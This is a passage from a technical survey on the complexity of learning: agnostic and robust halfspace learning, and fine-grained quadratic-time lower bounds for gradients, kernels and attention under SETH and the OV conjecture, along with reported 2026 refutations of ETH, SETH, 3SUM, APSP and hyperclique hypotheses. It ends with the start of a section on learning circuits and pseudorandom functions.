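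For the best halfspace f, the average of |f(x) − y| is 2·OPT, because each wrong label contributes 2. If some degree-k polynomial is within an average distance a of f, the same average for the fitted polynomial is at most 2·OPT + a. So with enough data, the final error is at most OPT + a/2, however the adversary chose the labels.

It remains to find how closely a polynomial can approximate a halfspace f. With Gaussian inputs, f depends on a single Gaussian variable z = w·x and jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary. If the boundary passes through the centre, the best straight line is 0.85z, which differs from f by 0.52 on average, so fitting a polynomial of degree 1 guarantees an error of about OPT + 0.26. The table shows the guarantees for higher degrees with 100 features.

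| Degree | Excess error over OPT | Coefficients to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 176,851 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 97 million |
| 19 | 0.10 | 5 × 10^21 |

The excess error shrinks like 1/√k, so the running time is d^O(1/ε²) for d features. For fixed ε this is polynomial in d, and γ tends to 0. In the example with ε = 0.1, there are far fewer coefficients than the roughly 10^242 sets of 100 points that the exhaustive search would try on 10,000 examples, but still far too many to fit. The learner also needs more data than the class requires. The sample bound in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) grows with the number of coefficients, as do the bounds for standard polynomial regression.

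On the hypercube, where each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, low-degree polynomials work because halfspaces are stable. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) cites a theorem that redrawing each bit with probability δ changes a halfspace's label with probability at most (5/4)√δ. Redrawing also shrinks the degree-k part of any function by a factor of (1 − δ)^k. If high-degree terms made up most of a halfspace, a little redrawing would often change its labels, as it does for a parity on many bits.

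*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) states the resulting rule that, for any class, a degree of order 1/δ is enough, where δ is the amount of redrawing that changes the label with probability ε²/2.32. For halfspaces, the degree is of order 1/ε⁴, or about 84,000 at ε = 0.1. Later polynomial constructions reduced the order to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

### Turning the polynomial into a halfspace

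Polynomial regression is improper because it outputs the sign of a polynomial rather than a halfspace. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) points out that evaluating such a rule on a single new input takes d^poly(1/ε) time. The same paper gave the first non-trivial proper learner for Gaussian inputs, which runs in d^O(1/ε⁴) time according to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026). *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (May 2026) lowered this to d^O(1/ε²), the same as for improper regression.

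Proper learners of this kind use the fitted polynomial to find a few directions that matter, then enumerate candidate halfspaces within them. The list in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* has at most exp(O(log(1/ε)/ε⁴)) candidates, independent of d. The NP-hardness of proper fitting concerns worst-case inputs, so it does not rule out these learners.

### Settling for a constant multiple of OPT

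The lower bounds for Gaussian inputs rule out achieving error OPT + ε in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but they do not exclude a polynomial-time learner with error at most C·OPT + ε for some constant C. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long gave such a learner in 2014, using a technique called localisation.

Localisation algorithms use the hinge loss, a convex loss that increases with a misclassified point's distance from the boundary. Over the whole dataset, a few distant mislabelled points can outweigh many correctly labelled points near the boundary. Localisation avoids this by fitting only the points near the current boundary.

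Two halfspaces through the centre of a Gaussian disagree on a fraction θ/π of the inputs, where θ is the angle between them in radians. If the current guess is within θ of the best halfspace, nearly all their disagreements lie in a band of width order θ around the guess's boundary. The learner minimises the hinge loss over the points in this band, considering only halfspaces within θ of the guess. All these points are close to the boundary, so none can dominate the loss. This produces a new guess within θ/2 of the best halfspace, and the learner repeats the step with a band half as wide.

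Eventually the band becomes so thin that the adversary can corrupt a large fraction of its labels. With OPT = 1%, the adversary can corrupt at most 5% of the labels in a band that contains 20% of the points, but up to half the labels in a band that contains 2%. The learner has to stop narrowing the band before then, which leaves an angle, and therefore an error, proportional to OPT.

In 2015, Amit Daniely reduced the constant for Gaussian inputs to 1 + μ for any fixed μ > 0, still in polynomial time. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because their hard cases all have OPT close to 1/2.

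If the boundary is far from the centre, one label may be so rare that wrong labels outnumber it. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, uses the noisy labels to find a region where the two sides of the boundary are more evenly balanced. Learning within this region then reduces to the case of a boundary through the centre. The algorithm outputs a halfspace with error C·OPT + ε in polynomial time for any full-dimensional log-concave distribution, even if its mean and covariance are unknown.

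### Binary inputs

Localisation fails on the hypercube because many inputs can lie at the same distance from a boundary. For the weights (1, 1, 0, …, 0), w·x is 0 for half of the inputs and ±2 for the others. Depending on the threshold, a thin band around the boundary contains a large share of the data or none of it.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this case that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The algorithm finds the few variables with the most influence on the label, then tries two approaches and keeps the better result.

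The first approach assumes that those variables nearly determine the label. The learner then needs so few examples that all their labels are probably correct, and linear programming finds a rule. For instance, if one label in a million is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has no wrong labels 99.9% of the time.

The second approach assumes the remaining variables all have small weights. Their combined contribution then behaves like Gaussian noise, so the chance of a positive label rises smoothly with the weighted sum of the influential variables. The learner fits that curve by convex optimisation, then finds the small weights by minimising the hinge loss.

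The guarantee is an error of order OPT^(1/25) + ε, which is far too weak to use. When OPT is 1%, OPT^(1/25) is 83%, and it falls to 10% only when OPT is 10^−25. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent may be improvable. The fastest earlier algorithm with this type of guarantee took poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε) time, so the advance is in the dependence on ε.

There is strong evidence that polynomial regression is close to the best possible for achieving error OPT + ε on the hypercube. A parity on k bits agrees with the majority vote of those bits, or with its opposite, on about 1/2 + 0.4/√k of the inputs (69% for k = 5). An agnostic learner for halfspaces with ε somewhat below 0.4/√k can therefore detect a parity on k bits, and moderate random noise only reduces the required ε by a constant factor. If the learner ran in d^O(1/ε^(2−β)) time for some β > 0, it would solve noisy parity on k bits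 in d^o(k) time, contrary to the standard conjecture.

### Competing only with stable rules

Smoothed agnostic learning, which Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Meka and others introduced in 2024, keeps the adversarial labels but relaxes the benchmark. The new benchmark, OPT_σ, is the lowest error that any halfspace achieves when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of its input. The learner still sees the original inputs and has to reach error OPT_σ + ε on them.

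With σ = 0.1, the perturbation moves a point at distance 0.1 across the boundary 16% of the time, but a point at distance 0.3 only 0.1% of the time. OPT_σ is therefore close to OPT if few inputs lie near the best boundary, but is a much easier benchmark to meet if many do.

The perturbation also smooths the halfspace's jump, so polynomials can approximate the halfspace more easily. When the inputs are Gaussian, the perturbation shrinks the degree-k part of a rule by a factor of (1 + σ²)^(k/2), up to a rescaling of the rule, so degrees above about log(1/ε)/σ² hardly matter. Polynomial regression then takes d^O(log(1/ε)/σ²) time. Ignoring constants, at σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the exponent is about 460, compared with 10,000 for ordinary agnostic learning.

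Nearly the same bound holds for every subgaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Ordinary agnostic learning is believed to be intractable for some of these distributions. Diakonikolas and Kane proved in February 2026 that, when σ ≥ ε, any SQ algorithm needs complexity d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)), even for Gaussian inputs. This leaves a gap, because the upper bound's exponent is roughly the product of these two terms rather than their sum.

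For binary inputs, Kou and Meka replace the Gaussian perturbation with flips of each bit with probability σ. *A Near-optimal SQ Lower Bound for Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Boolean Halfspaces* (2026) shows that polynomial regression then takes d^O(log(1/ε)/σ) time on the uniform hypercube, and proves a lower bound of d^Ω(log(1 + σ/ε²)/σ) for SQ algorithms. As σ approaches 0, the exponent in the lower bound tends to 1/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning.

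### Corrupted inputs as well as labels

In the contamination model, an adversary replaces a fraction η of the training examples, both inputs and labels, with anything it likes. The learner's error is measured against the true rule on clean data. Even exact ERM may have an error of 2η. It makes at most ηm mistakes on the corrupted sample of m examples, but these could all be on genuine examples, and it could also be wrong on the ηm genuine examples that the adversary removed.

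Sometimes no deterministic rule can guarantee an error below 2η. Suppose the adversary can corrupt η = 5% of the examples, and one type of email makes up 10% of them. The adversary flips the labels on half of the emails of this type, so the data contain equal numbers of each label. Any fixed prediction for this type may then be wrong every time, adding 10% to the error, while predicting by a coin flip adds only 5% on average.

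Guy Blanc proved in 2026 that a randomised predictor can always reach error η + ε, but gave no efficient way to find one. In September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues showed in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* how to find one in polynomial time with an ERM oracle. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rules and predicts by their weighted majority vote. In each round, it shifts weight towards rules that disagree with the vote on more inputs than corruption could explain if the rule were true. Averaged over the rounds, the votes have error at most η + ε against the true rule.

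ERM for halfspaces is NP-hard in the worst case, so the oracle result does not give an efficient algorithm. Klivans and colleagues instead use polynomial approximation for inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube. They reach error η + ε in d^Õ(1/ε²) time, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the time needed when only the labels are adversarial.

### Letting the learner choose its inputs

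A membership query lets the learner pick any input and ask for its label. This removes the obstacle that noisy parity creates on the hypercube. To find out whether a secret parity uses a certain bit, the learner compares the labels of two inputs that differ only in that bit. With a noise rate of 0.1, the comparison gives the right answer 82% of the time, and a majority vote over many pairs makes an error unlikely.

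*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gave an algorithm that uses queries to learn halfspaces agnostically under Gaussian inputs in poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε) time. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, November 2026) gave a proper learner for the uniform hypercube that runs in poly(d) + 2^poly(1/ε) time. For any labelling function, it outputs a halfspace with error at most OPT + ε. The best known time on the hypercube had been d^poly(1/ε), with either random examples or queries. In the new bound, the power of d no longer grows as ε shrinks.

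Neeman combines the query algorithm with boosting to get a proper learner that uses only random examples. Its running time is that of polynomial regression plus a term that depends only on ε. It appears to be the first proper agnostic learner on the hypercube that uses random examples and runs in 2^o(d) time for every fixed ε.

Queries may not make the dependence on ε polynomial. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a query algorithm for Gaussian inputs that runs in polynomial time with error O(OPT) + ε, and describes a constant factor over OPT as the best possible for proper learners.

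The last table lists the best running times for each kind of noise. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d and 1/ε, with η fixed below 1/2.

| Noise | Inputs | Error | Best time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Any | OPT + ε | Polynomial | Matches up to the power |
| Massart | Any | η + ε | Polynomial | Superpolynomial for error below a constant times η (SQ, LWE) |
| Massart | Log-concave, boundary through the centre | OPT + ε | Polynomial | Matches up to the power |
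| Adversarial labels | Any | Slightly below 1/2 | No polynomial-time algorithm known | Superpolynomial (lattice problems) |
| Adversarial labels | Gaussian | OPT + ε | d^O(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) (SQ), nearly the same from LWE |
| Adversarial labels | Uniform hypercube | OPT + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | Nearly the same from sparse noisy parity |
| Adversarial labels | Log-concave | C·OPT + ε | Polynomial | Matches up to the power |
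| Adversarial labels | Uniform hypercube | About OPT^(1/25) + ε | Polynomial | Matches up to the power |
| Adversarial labels, smoothed benchmark | Subgaussian | OPT_σ + ε | d^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/ε)) | d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)) for σ ≥ ε (SQ) |
| Contaminated examples | Gaussian or uniform hypercube | η + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | Error below η is impossible in general, even with unlimited time |
| Adversarial labels, with queries | Uniform hypercube | OPT + ε | poly(d) + 2^poly(1/ε) | No matching bound known |

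## Quadratic-time barriers and the refutation of SETH

A learner can minimise a convex loss in polynomial time however many hypotheses there are, so for methods such as support vector machines γ is close to 0. The running time then depends mainly on the number of training examples. An algorithm that takes n² steps on n examples counts as efficient in the earlier sections, but at a billion steps a second it needs 17 minutes for a million examples and 116 days for a hundred million. NP-hardness cannot show whether a faster algorithm exists, because it does not distinguish n steps from n². Fine-grained complexity addresses this by proving conditional lower bounds on the exponent.

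### Methods that compare every pair of examples

A kernel method predicts the label of an input by measuring its similarity to the training inputs. The Gaussian kernel gives two inputs x and x′ the similarity exp(−C‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls quickly with distance. A kernel support vector machine assigns each training example a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum of similarities. Kernel ridge regression fits the same kind of sum to numerical labels by least squares. The standard algorithms for both use a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. For a million examples, this table has 10^12 entries and takes up 8 terabytes at 64 bits per entry.

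Backurs and colleagues proved that solving either problem to high accuracy takes nearly n² time, meaning that no algorithm runs in n^(2−δ) time for any fixed δ > 0. The same bound holds for training only the last layer of a neural network with n hidden units on about n examples. They also proved that computing a single gradient, the list of slopes that gradient descent uses for one step, takes nearly m times n time for m examples and n hidden units.

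All four results assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which was refuted in October 2026. The reductions are still correct, but what each one now implies depends on the problem it starts from.

### Orthogonal Vectors

The input to the Orthogonal Vectors (OV) problem is two lists of n binary vectors with d coordinates each. The task is to decide whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to some vector in the second, meaning that no coordinate is 1 in both. Checking every pair takes about n²d steps. The OV conjecture states that for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−δ) time when d = c log n.

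Researchers used to derive this conjecture from SETH, a hypothesis about k-SAT. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most k variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^N steps. SETH stated that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) time.

The reduction from k-SAT to OV splits the variables into two halves. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates it with the formula

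(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

Each setting of the x variables becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause. The coordinate is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. For example, setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 satisfies the second and third clauses, so its vector is 100. The settings of the y variables become vectors in the same way. An x setting and a y setting together satisfy the formula exactly when no coordinate is 1 in both vectors.

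With N variables, each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors. An OV algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would therefore decide the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH ruled out for large k.

### How a gradient counts orthogonal pairs

Backurs and colleagues turn each vector a in the first list into a training example with the label +1, and each vector b in the second list into a hidden unit that outputs max(0, 1 − 2a·b) on input a. This unit is a ReLU with incoming weights −2b and a bias of 1. It outputs 1 if a and b are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and all these weights start at 0.

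The hinge loss of an example with label +1 is max(0, 1 − output), which has slope −1 when the output is 0. The slope of the total loss with respect to one unit's weight is therefore minus the number of examples orthogonal to that unit's vector. The table shows the units' outputs for Zhou's formula, with the vectors in brackets.

| Example: setting of x₁x₂ | Unit 00 (110) | Unit 01 (100) | Unit 10 (011) | Unit 11 (001) |
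|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (101) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 (100) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (011) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 (010) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope for the unit's weight | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The slopes add up to −5, and the formula has exactly five satisfying assignments. Computing the gradient therefore lets us count the solutions with a few more additions, so a fast gradient algorithm would give a fast algorithm for OV.

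The usual method, backpropagation, processes the examples one at a time and evaluates every unit on each. With n = 1,000,000 examples and m = 10,000 units, that is 10^10 evaluations. Before this result, nothing ruled out a method that processed the whole batch together in about (n + m) log n steps when the inputs have few dimensions, or around 13 million steps here.

### Training the last layer

The reduction for last-layer training uses the same table, but with the lowest possible loss in place of a slope. If an example has an orthogonal partner, a large weight on that partner's unit reduces the example's hinge loss to 0. An example without a partner gets output 0 whatever the weights are, so its loss stays at 1. In the table, only the first example has no partner, so the lowest total loss is 1. It would be 4 if no two vectors were orthogonal.

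Some other units, such as sigmoids, output a tiny positive number instead of 0 when the vectors are not orthogonal, and enormous weights could amplify it. Backurs and colleagues prevent this by adding n pairs of examples with identical inputs and opposite labels, on which the units give very small outputs. Each pair adds at least 2 to the loss whatever the weights are, and much more if the weights are enormous. The lowest total loss for the table becomes 9, compared with 12 if there were no orthogonal pairs. In general, the lowest loss is about 3n without an orthogonal pair and at most about 3n − 1 with one.

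### Kernels and close pairs

For kernel methods, Backurs and colleagues start from a different problem, which is to decide whether some vector in one list of binary vectors differs from some vector in a second list in fewer than t places. They set C = 100 ln n, so each additional difference between two vectors divides their similarity by n^100. One close pair then contributes far more than all the other pairs combined.

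To detect such a pair, they train a support vector machine three times: on the first list with every label +1, on the second with every label −1, and on both together. If there are no close pairs, the two lists barely affect each other, and the combined minimum is almost exactly the sum of the separate minima. A close pair raises the combined minimum by a larger amount. For ridge regression, a similar comparison uses the sum of the entries in the inverse of the similarity table.

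Backurs and colleagues derived the hardness of this problem from SETH, but it also follows from the OV conjecture by a short calculation. The reduction takes vectors a and b of length d and appends 2d places to each. It fills in 1s among the first d new places of a, and among the last d new places of b, until each vector has exactly d ones. It then flips every bit of b. The two resulting vectors differ in exactly d + 2(a·b) places. For example, the orthogonal vectors 100 and 011 become 100110000 and 100111011, which differ in three places. The vectors 101 and 110, which share a 1, become 101100000 and 001111011, which differ in five. Finding a pair that differs in fewer than d + 1 places therefore solves OV. All four bounds hold if the OV conjecture is true, even if SETH is false.

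### Why approximate answers escape

The reductions need very accurate solutions. In last-layer training, a single orthogonal pair may change the loss on just one of 3n examples, so the learner must find the minimum to within a factor of 1 + 1/(4n). When n is a million, that is one part in four million. The kernel results require a relative error smaller than e^(−(ln n)²), which is about 10^−83 for a million examples, while double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. Theorists still study such accuracies because some optimisation methods have running times that grow only with the logarithm of 1/error, so in principle they can reach 83 digits in moderate time.

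Learning needs much less accuracy, because the training error of a rule differs from its true error by roughly 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million examples. Minimising the training loss to seven digits therefore does little to improve predictions. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples. The number of steps grows as a power of 1/error rather than as log(1/error), but for convex losses it need not grow with n. Backurs and colleagues regard their results as support for this method, because it avoids quadratic running time by giving up high accuracy.

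The lower bounds also exclude only methods that are fast and highly accurate on every dataset, so they are consistent with faster approximations on easier datasets. When the similarity table has a simple structure, the Nyström method can approximate it from a sample of its columns, and random features can replace the kernel with a short list of computed features.

### Attention

The attention step in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also compares all pairs of tokens. For each of n tokens, it computes a weighted average of numbers called values, one per token. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key.

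OV reduces directly to this step. The queries are the vectors a multiplied by −2 ln n, and the keys are the vectors b, each with value 1. One extra key is all zeros and has value 0. Before normalisation, the extra key and any key orthogonal to the query each have weight 1, and every other key has weight at most 1/n². The average is therefore at least 1/2 if a has an orthogonal partner and at most 1/n otherwise.

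Even a rough approximation of attention would therefore solve OV, so accepting low accuracy does not help here. The construction needs scores of order log n, however, so keeping the scores small does help. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a matching threshold in 2023. Under SETH, approximating attention takes nearly quadratic time once the vectors' entries can be of order √(log n), and they gave a nearly linear-time algorithm for smaller entries.

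### The refutation of SETH

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the weaker of the two conjectures. It stated that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

2^O(N · log log N / √(log N))

apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than N, so ETH is false, and so is SETH, which implies it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms count the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists, and both results have proofs in Lean. A month later, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained proof that takes 18 pages.

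The improvement appears extremely slowly as the number of variables, N, grows. Ignoring constants, the factor log log N / √(log N) is 1 for 2^16 variables, 3/4 for 2^64 and 1/2 for 2^256. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider included the constants and calculated that OpenAI's algorithm performs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

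The refutation still matters for theory, because SETH was a claim about how running time grows and many proofs relied on it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the consequences of ETH and SETH may be true even though the hypotheses are false. It adds that the new algorithm does not help with problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

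The new method is hard to apply to OV for a similar reason. Choosing one vector from each list takes only 2 log₂n binary variables. But a direct encoding needs a separate clause to exclude each non-orthogonal pair, and that clause must include all the variables to identify the pair. The clauses therefore get longer as n grows, whereas the new algorithms require a fixed clause length. Chukhin (2026) confirms in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody knows how to use these algorithms to solve OV in n^(2−δ) time.

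### Three more hypotheses

Several other central conjectures of fine-grained complexity were refuted at about the same time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero, and researchers had conjectured that it takes essentially n² time. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of an n-point network, and the conjectured time was n³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) credits Anthropic with algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote them up in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

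The savings are tiny, but the conjecture rules out every fixed saving, so one is enough to refute it. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the many reductions from these two problems as intact but without a valid source of hardness.

The hyperclique hypothesis bears more directly on the ERM bounds, because it had separately supported the hardness of OV in moderately high dimensions. It stated that, given n points and a list of triples of those points, finding k points whose triples are all on the list takes essentially n^k time, with a similar claim for groups larger than three. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) disproved it in November with an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI models.

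For k = 4, the number of solutions is a sum, over all choices of four points, of a product of four table entries. Earlier work had shown that combining the tables in any one fixed order takes n⁴ steps. Fischer's algorithm repeatedly applies a version for matrices of the identity

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)

to break the sum into many smaller ones, then chooses the cheaper of two orders for each. The total time is about n^3.99999. Anthropic's satisfiability algorithm also rewrites a count as a sum of positive and negative terms and chooses an evaluation order for each.

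OV has therefore lost both SETH and the hyperclique hypothesis as support. Their failure does not imply that OV is easy. But both had survived many years of attempts to refute them, so the lack of a fast OV algorithm is weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2017.

### Evidence for the OV conjecture itself

The best known OV algorithm, by Amir Abboud, Ryan Williams and Huacheng Yu, takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps when d = c log n. The exponent is below 2 for any fixed c but approaches 2 as c grows, so the algorithm does not contradict the conjecture.

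Chukhin gives new unconditional evidence from constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs. Exhaustive search for OV needs only three layers. The first checks, for every pair of vectors and every coordinate, that at least one of the two entries is 0. The second checks that this holds in every coordinate, and the third checks whether any pair passed. The circuit has about n²d gates.

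Chukhin proves that for every fixed depth and every ε > 0, any such circuit needs at least n^(2−ε) gates when d is a large enough power of log n, so increasing the depth to a larger constant cannot lower the exponent below 2 by a fixed amount. Circuits with three layers need on the order of n² wires even when d is only slightly above log₂n.

However, constant-depth circuits need exponentially many gates to compute the parity of their inputs, which an ordinary program can do in one pass. This weakness matters because the algorithms that refuted the other hypotheses rely on long sums in which positive and negative terms cancel. Chukhin's theorem makes it unlikely that a combination of local checks will solve OV quickly, but it provides little evidence against algebraic methods that use such cancellation.

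### Hypotheses that could replace SETH

One candidate hypothesis, which allows clauses of any length, states that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas with N variables and M clauses in 2^((1−ε)N) · poly(M) time for any ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists it as still open, because the new algorithms require clauses of fixed length.

The splitting reduction works for clauses of any length, so this hypothesis would also make OV hard. But the vectors have one coordinate per clause, and nobody knows how to reduce the number of clauses when their length is unlimited. The result would therefore rule out algorithms that run in n^(2−δ) time multiplied by a polynomial in d, but it would not show that OV is hard when d is close to log n. The gradient, last-layer and kernel bounds would carry over to inputs of higher dimension, though the kernel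 bounds would hold only at even greater accuracy, because the number of digits in the reduction grows in proportion to d.

Zhou relies on a narrower hypothesis that Wen Fang and colleagues proposed in 2026. They consider a special family of formulas with clauses of about log₂N variables. Each formula has either one solution or none, and changing a single clause can turn a formula with one solution into one with none. The hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm decides all of these formulas in 2^((1−δ)N) time for any δ > 0. Zhou shows that if this hypothesis holds, OV takes nearly quadratic time when d is slightly more than (log n)². This is closer to the original bound, but the hypothesis is new and has had little scrutiny.

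Brunner and colleagues favour the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. OpenAI's algorithm is consistent with SH because √(log N) grows more slowly than any power of N. SH does not support quadratic bounds, because a fast OV algorithm would yield a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^(0.95N) steps, which SH allows.

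It is more useful for exponential-time problems, such as the ERM instances for conjunctions that encode vertex cover. For a graph with n vertices, ETH implied that finding the best conjunction takes 2^Ω(n) time, so γ could not tend to 0. Now that ETH has failed, γ can tend to 0, because vertex cover translates into a formula whose number of variables is proportional to n, and the new algorithms solve these instances in 2^o(n) time. Under SH, however, γ cannot fall below n^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

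### Fitting networks and halfspaces in few dimensions

ETH also supported a bound on how ERM's running time grows with the dimension of the data. A hyperplane can split n points in d dimensions in only about n^d ways, so an algorithm can fit a halfspace or a single ReLU to noisy data in n^O(d) time by trying every split.

In 2022 Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier proved that, under ETH, no algorithm fits one ReLU in f(d)·n^o(d) time for any function f. In 2009 Panos Giannopoulos, Christian Knauer and Günter Rote had proved a similar bound for finding the largest set of linear inequalities that can all hold at once, which is the same task as fitting a halfspace with the fewest errors. Surbhi Goel and colleagues bounded how the time to train small ReLU networks grows as the allowed error shrinks. Some of their bounds assume a stronger version of ETH, so those bounds are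 no longer supported either.

The two bounds on dimension come from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. The reductions turn a search for k such points into a fitting problem whose dimension is proportional to k. These reductions remain valid, so what we can conclude about the difficulty of fitting now depends on what is known about clique.

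The reductions also show that both fitting problems are W[1]-hard with respect to d. W[1]-hard problems are believed to have no algorithm with running time f(k)·n^c, where k is a parameter of the input and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that clique has no such algorithm, and it could hold even if ETH fails. Under this assumption, the exponent of n in the time needed to fit a ReLU or a halfspace must grow with d.

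The exponent need not grow in proportion to d, though. The assumption would allow a running time of n^√d, for example, which for a thousand examples in 100 dimensions is 10^30 steps, compared with 10^300 for n^d. If we count one hypothesis for each of the roughly n^d ways of splitting the data, W[1]-hardness allows γ to tend to 0, whereas the old n^Ω(d) bound kept γ above a positive constant.

No known algorithm achieves such a reduction. In November 2026, Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published a faster algorithm for finding cliques of a fixed size, which refuted a conjecture about the exact constant in the exponent. But their algorithm does not solve clique in f(k)·n^o(k) time, and Chukhin notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to do so either.

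Szeider proposed a hypothesis that would restore the original bound. It concerns the k × k clique problem, in which the points form a k × k grid and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are joined to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k, or 2^(k log₂k), steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) steps. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that direct encodings of this problem as a formula need either clauses of growing length or too many variables for the new algorithms to help. According to Brunner and colleagues, the faster clique algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent on these grids. The hypothesis would exclude f(k)·n^o(k) algorithms for clique, and therefore f(d)·n^o(d) algorithms for fitting a ReLU or a halfspace.

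## Learning general circuits

Parities, halfspaces and small networks are all restricted classes. The most expressive class that a learner could use in practice consists of all circuits with at most s gates, where each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, of two values, each an input bit or the output of an earlier gate. Any program that runs for t steps has an equivalent circuit with about t log t gates, so circuits cover programs too.

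Naming a gate's two inputs takes about 2 log₂ s bits in a circuit of s gates. Renumbering the gates changes the description but not the circuit, so the number of different circuits is about 2^(s log₂ s). For s = 1,000 that is roughly 2^10,000. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample-size formula then gives about 5.5 million examples, whatever the noise.

Memorisation is a simple alternative to enumeration. If the inputs have n bits, a learner with on the order of 2^n/ε² examples can store the majority label of every input, which brings it within ε of OPT. With n = 100, this takes about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. A circuit with s gates reads at most s + 1 input bits, so when every bit matters, memorising takes at most about 2^s steps, and γ is at most about 1/log₂s. A learner with only 5.5 million examples cannot memorise, and enumeration is still the obvious method for it.

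### What P = NP would allow

If P = NP, ERM over circuits would take polynomial time, as it would for any class whose rules are short and quick to apply, so any proof of a superpolynomial lower bound must assume at least that P ≠ NP. The learner could fix the circuit's description one bit at a time, asking whether some circuit whose description starts with the bits chosen so far makes at most k errors. About s log s questions would determine the whole circuit.

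It is not known whether a satisfiability algorithm fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis would speed up this search. The direct translation into 3-SAT needs a variable for the value of every gate on every example. With s log s examples, it needs s² log s variables, far more than the s log s bits that describe the circuit.

### Pseudorandom functions

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build functions that are easy to compute with a key but look random to anyone without it. Their construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. To compute the function on the input 011, we stretch the k-bit key and keep the left half for the 0, stretch that half and keep the right half for the first 1, and do the same for the second 1. The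 first bit of the result is the output. The possible choices of halves form a binary tree with 2^n leaves for n-bit inputs, but each evaluation follows a single path and needs only n stretches.

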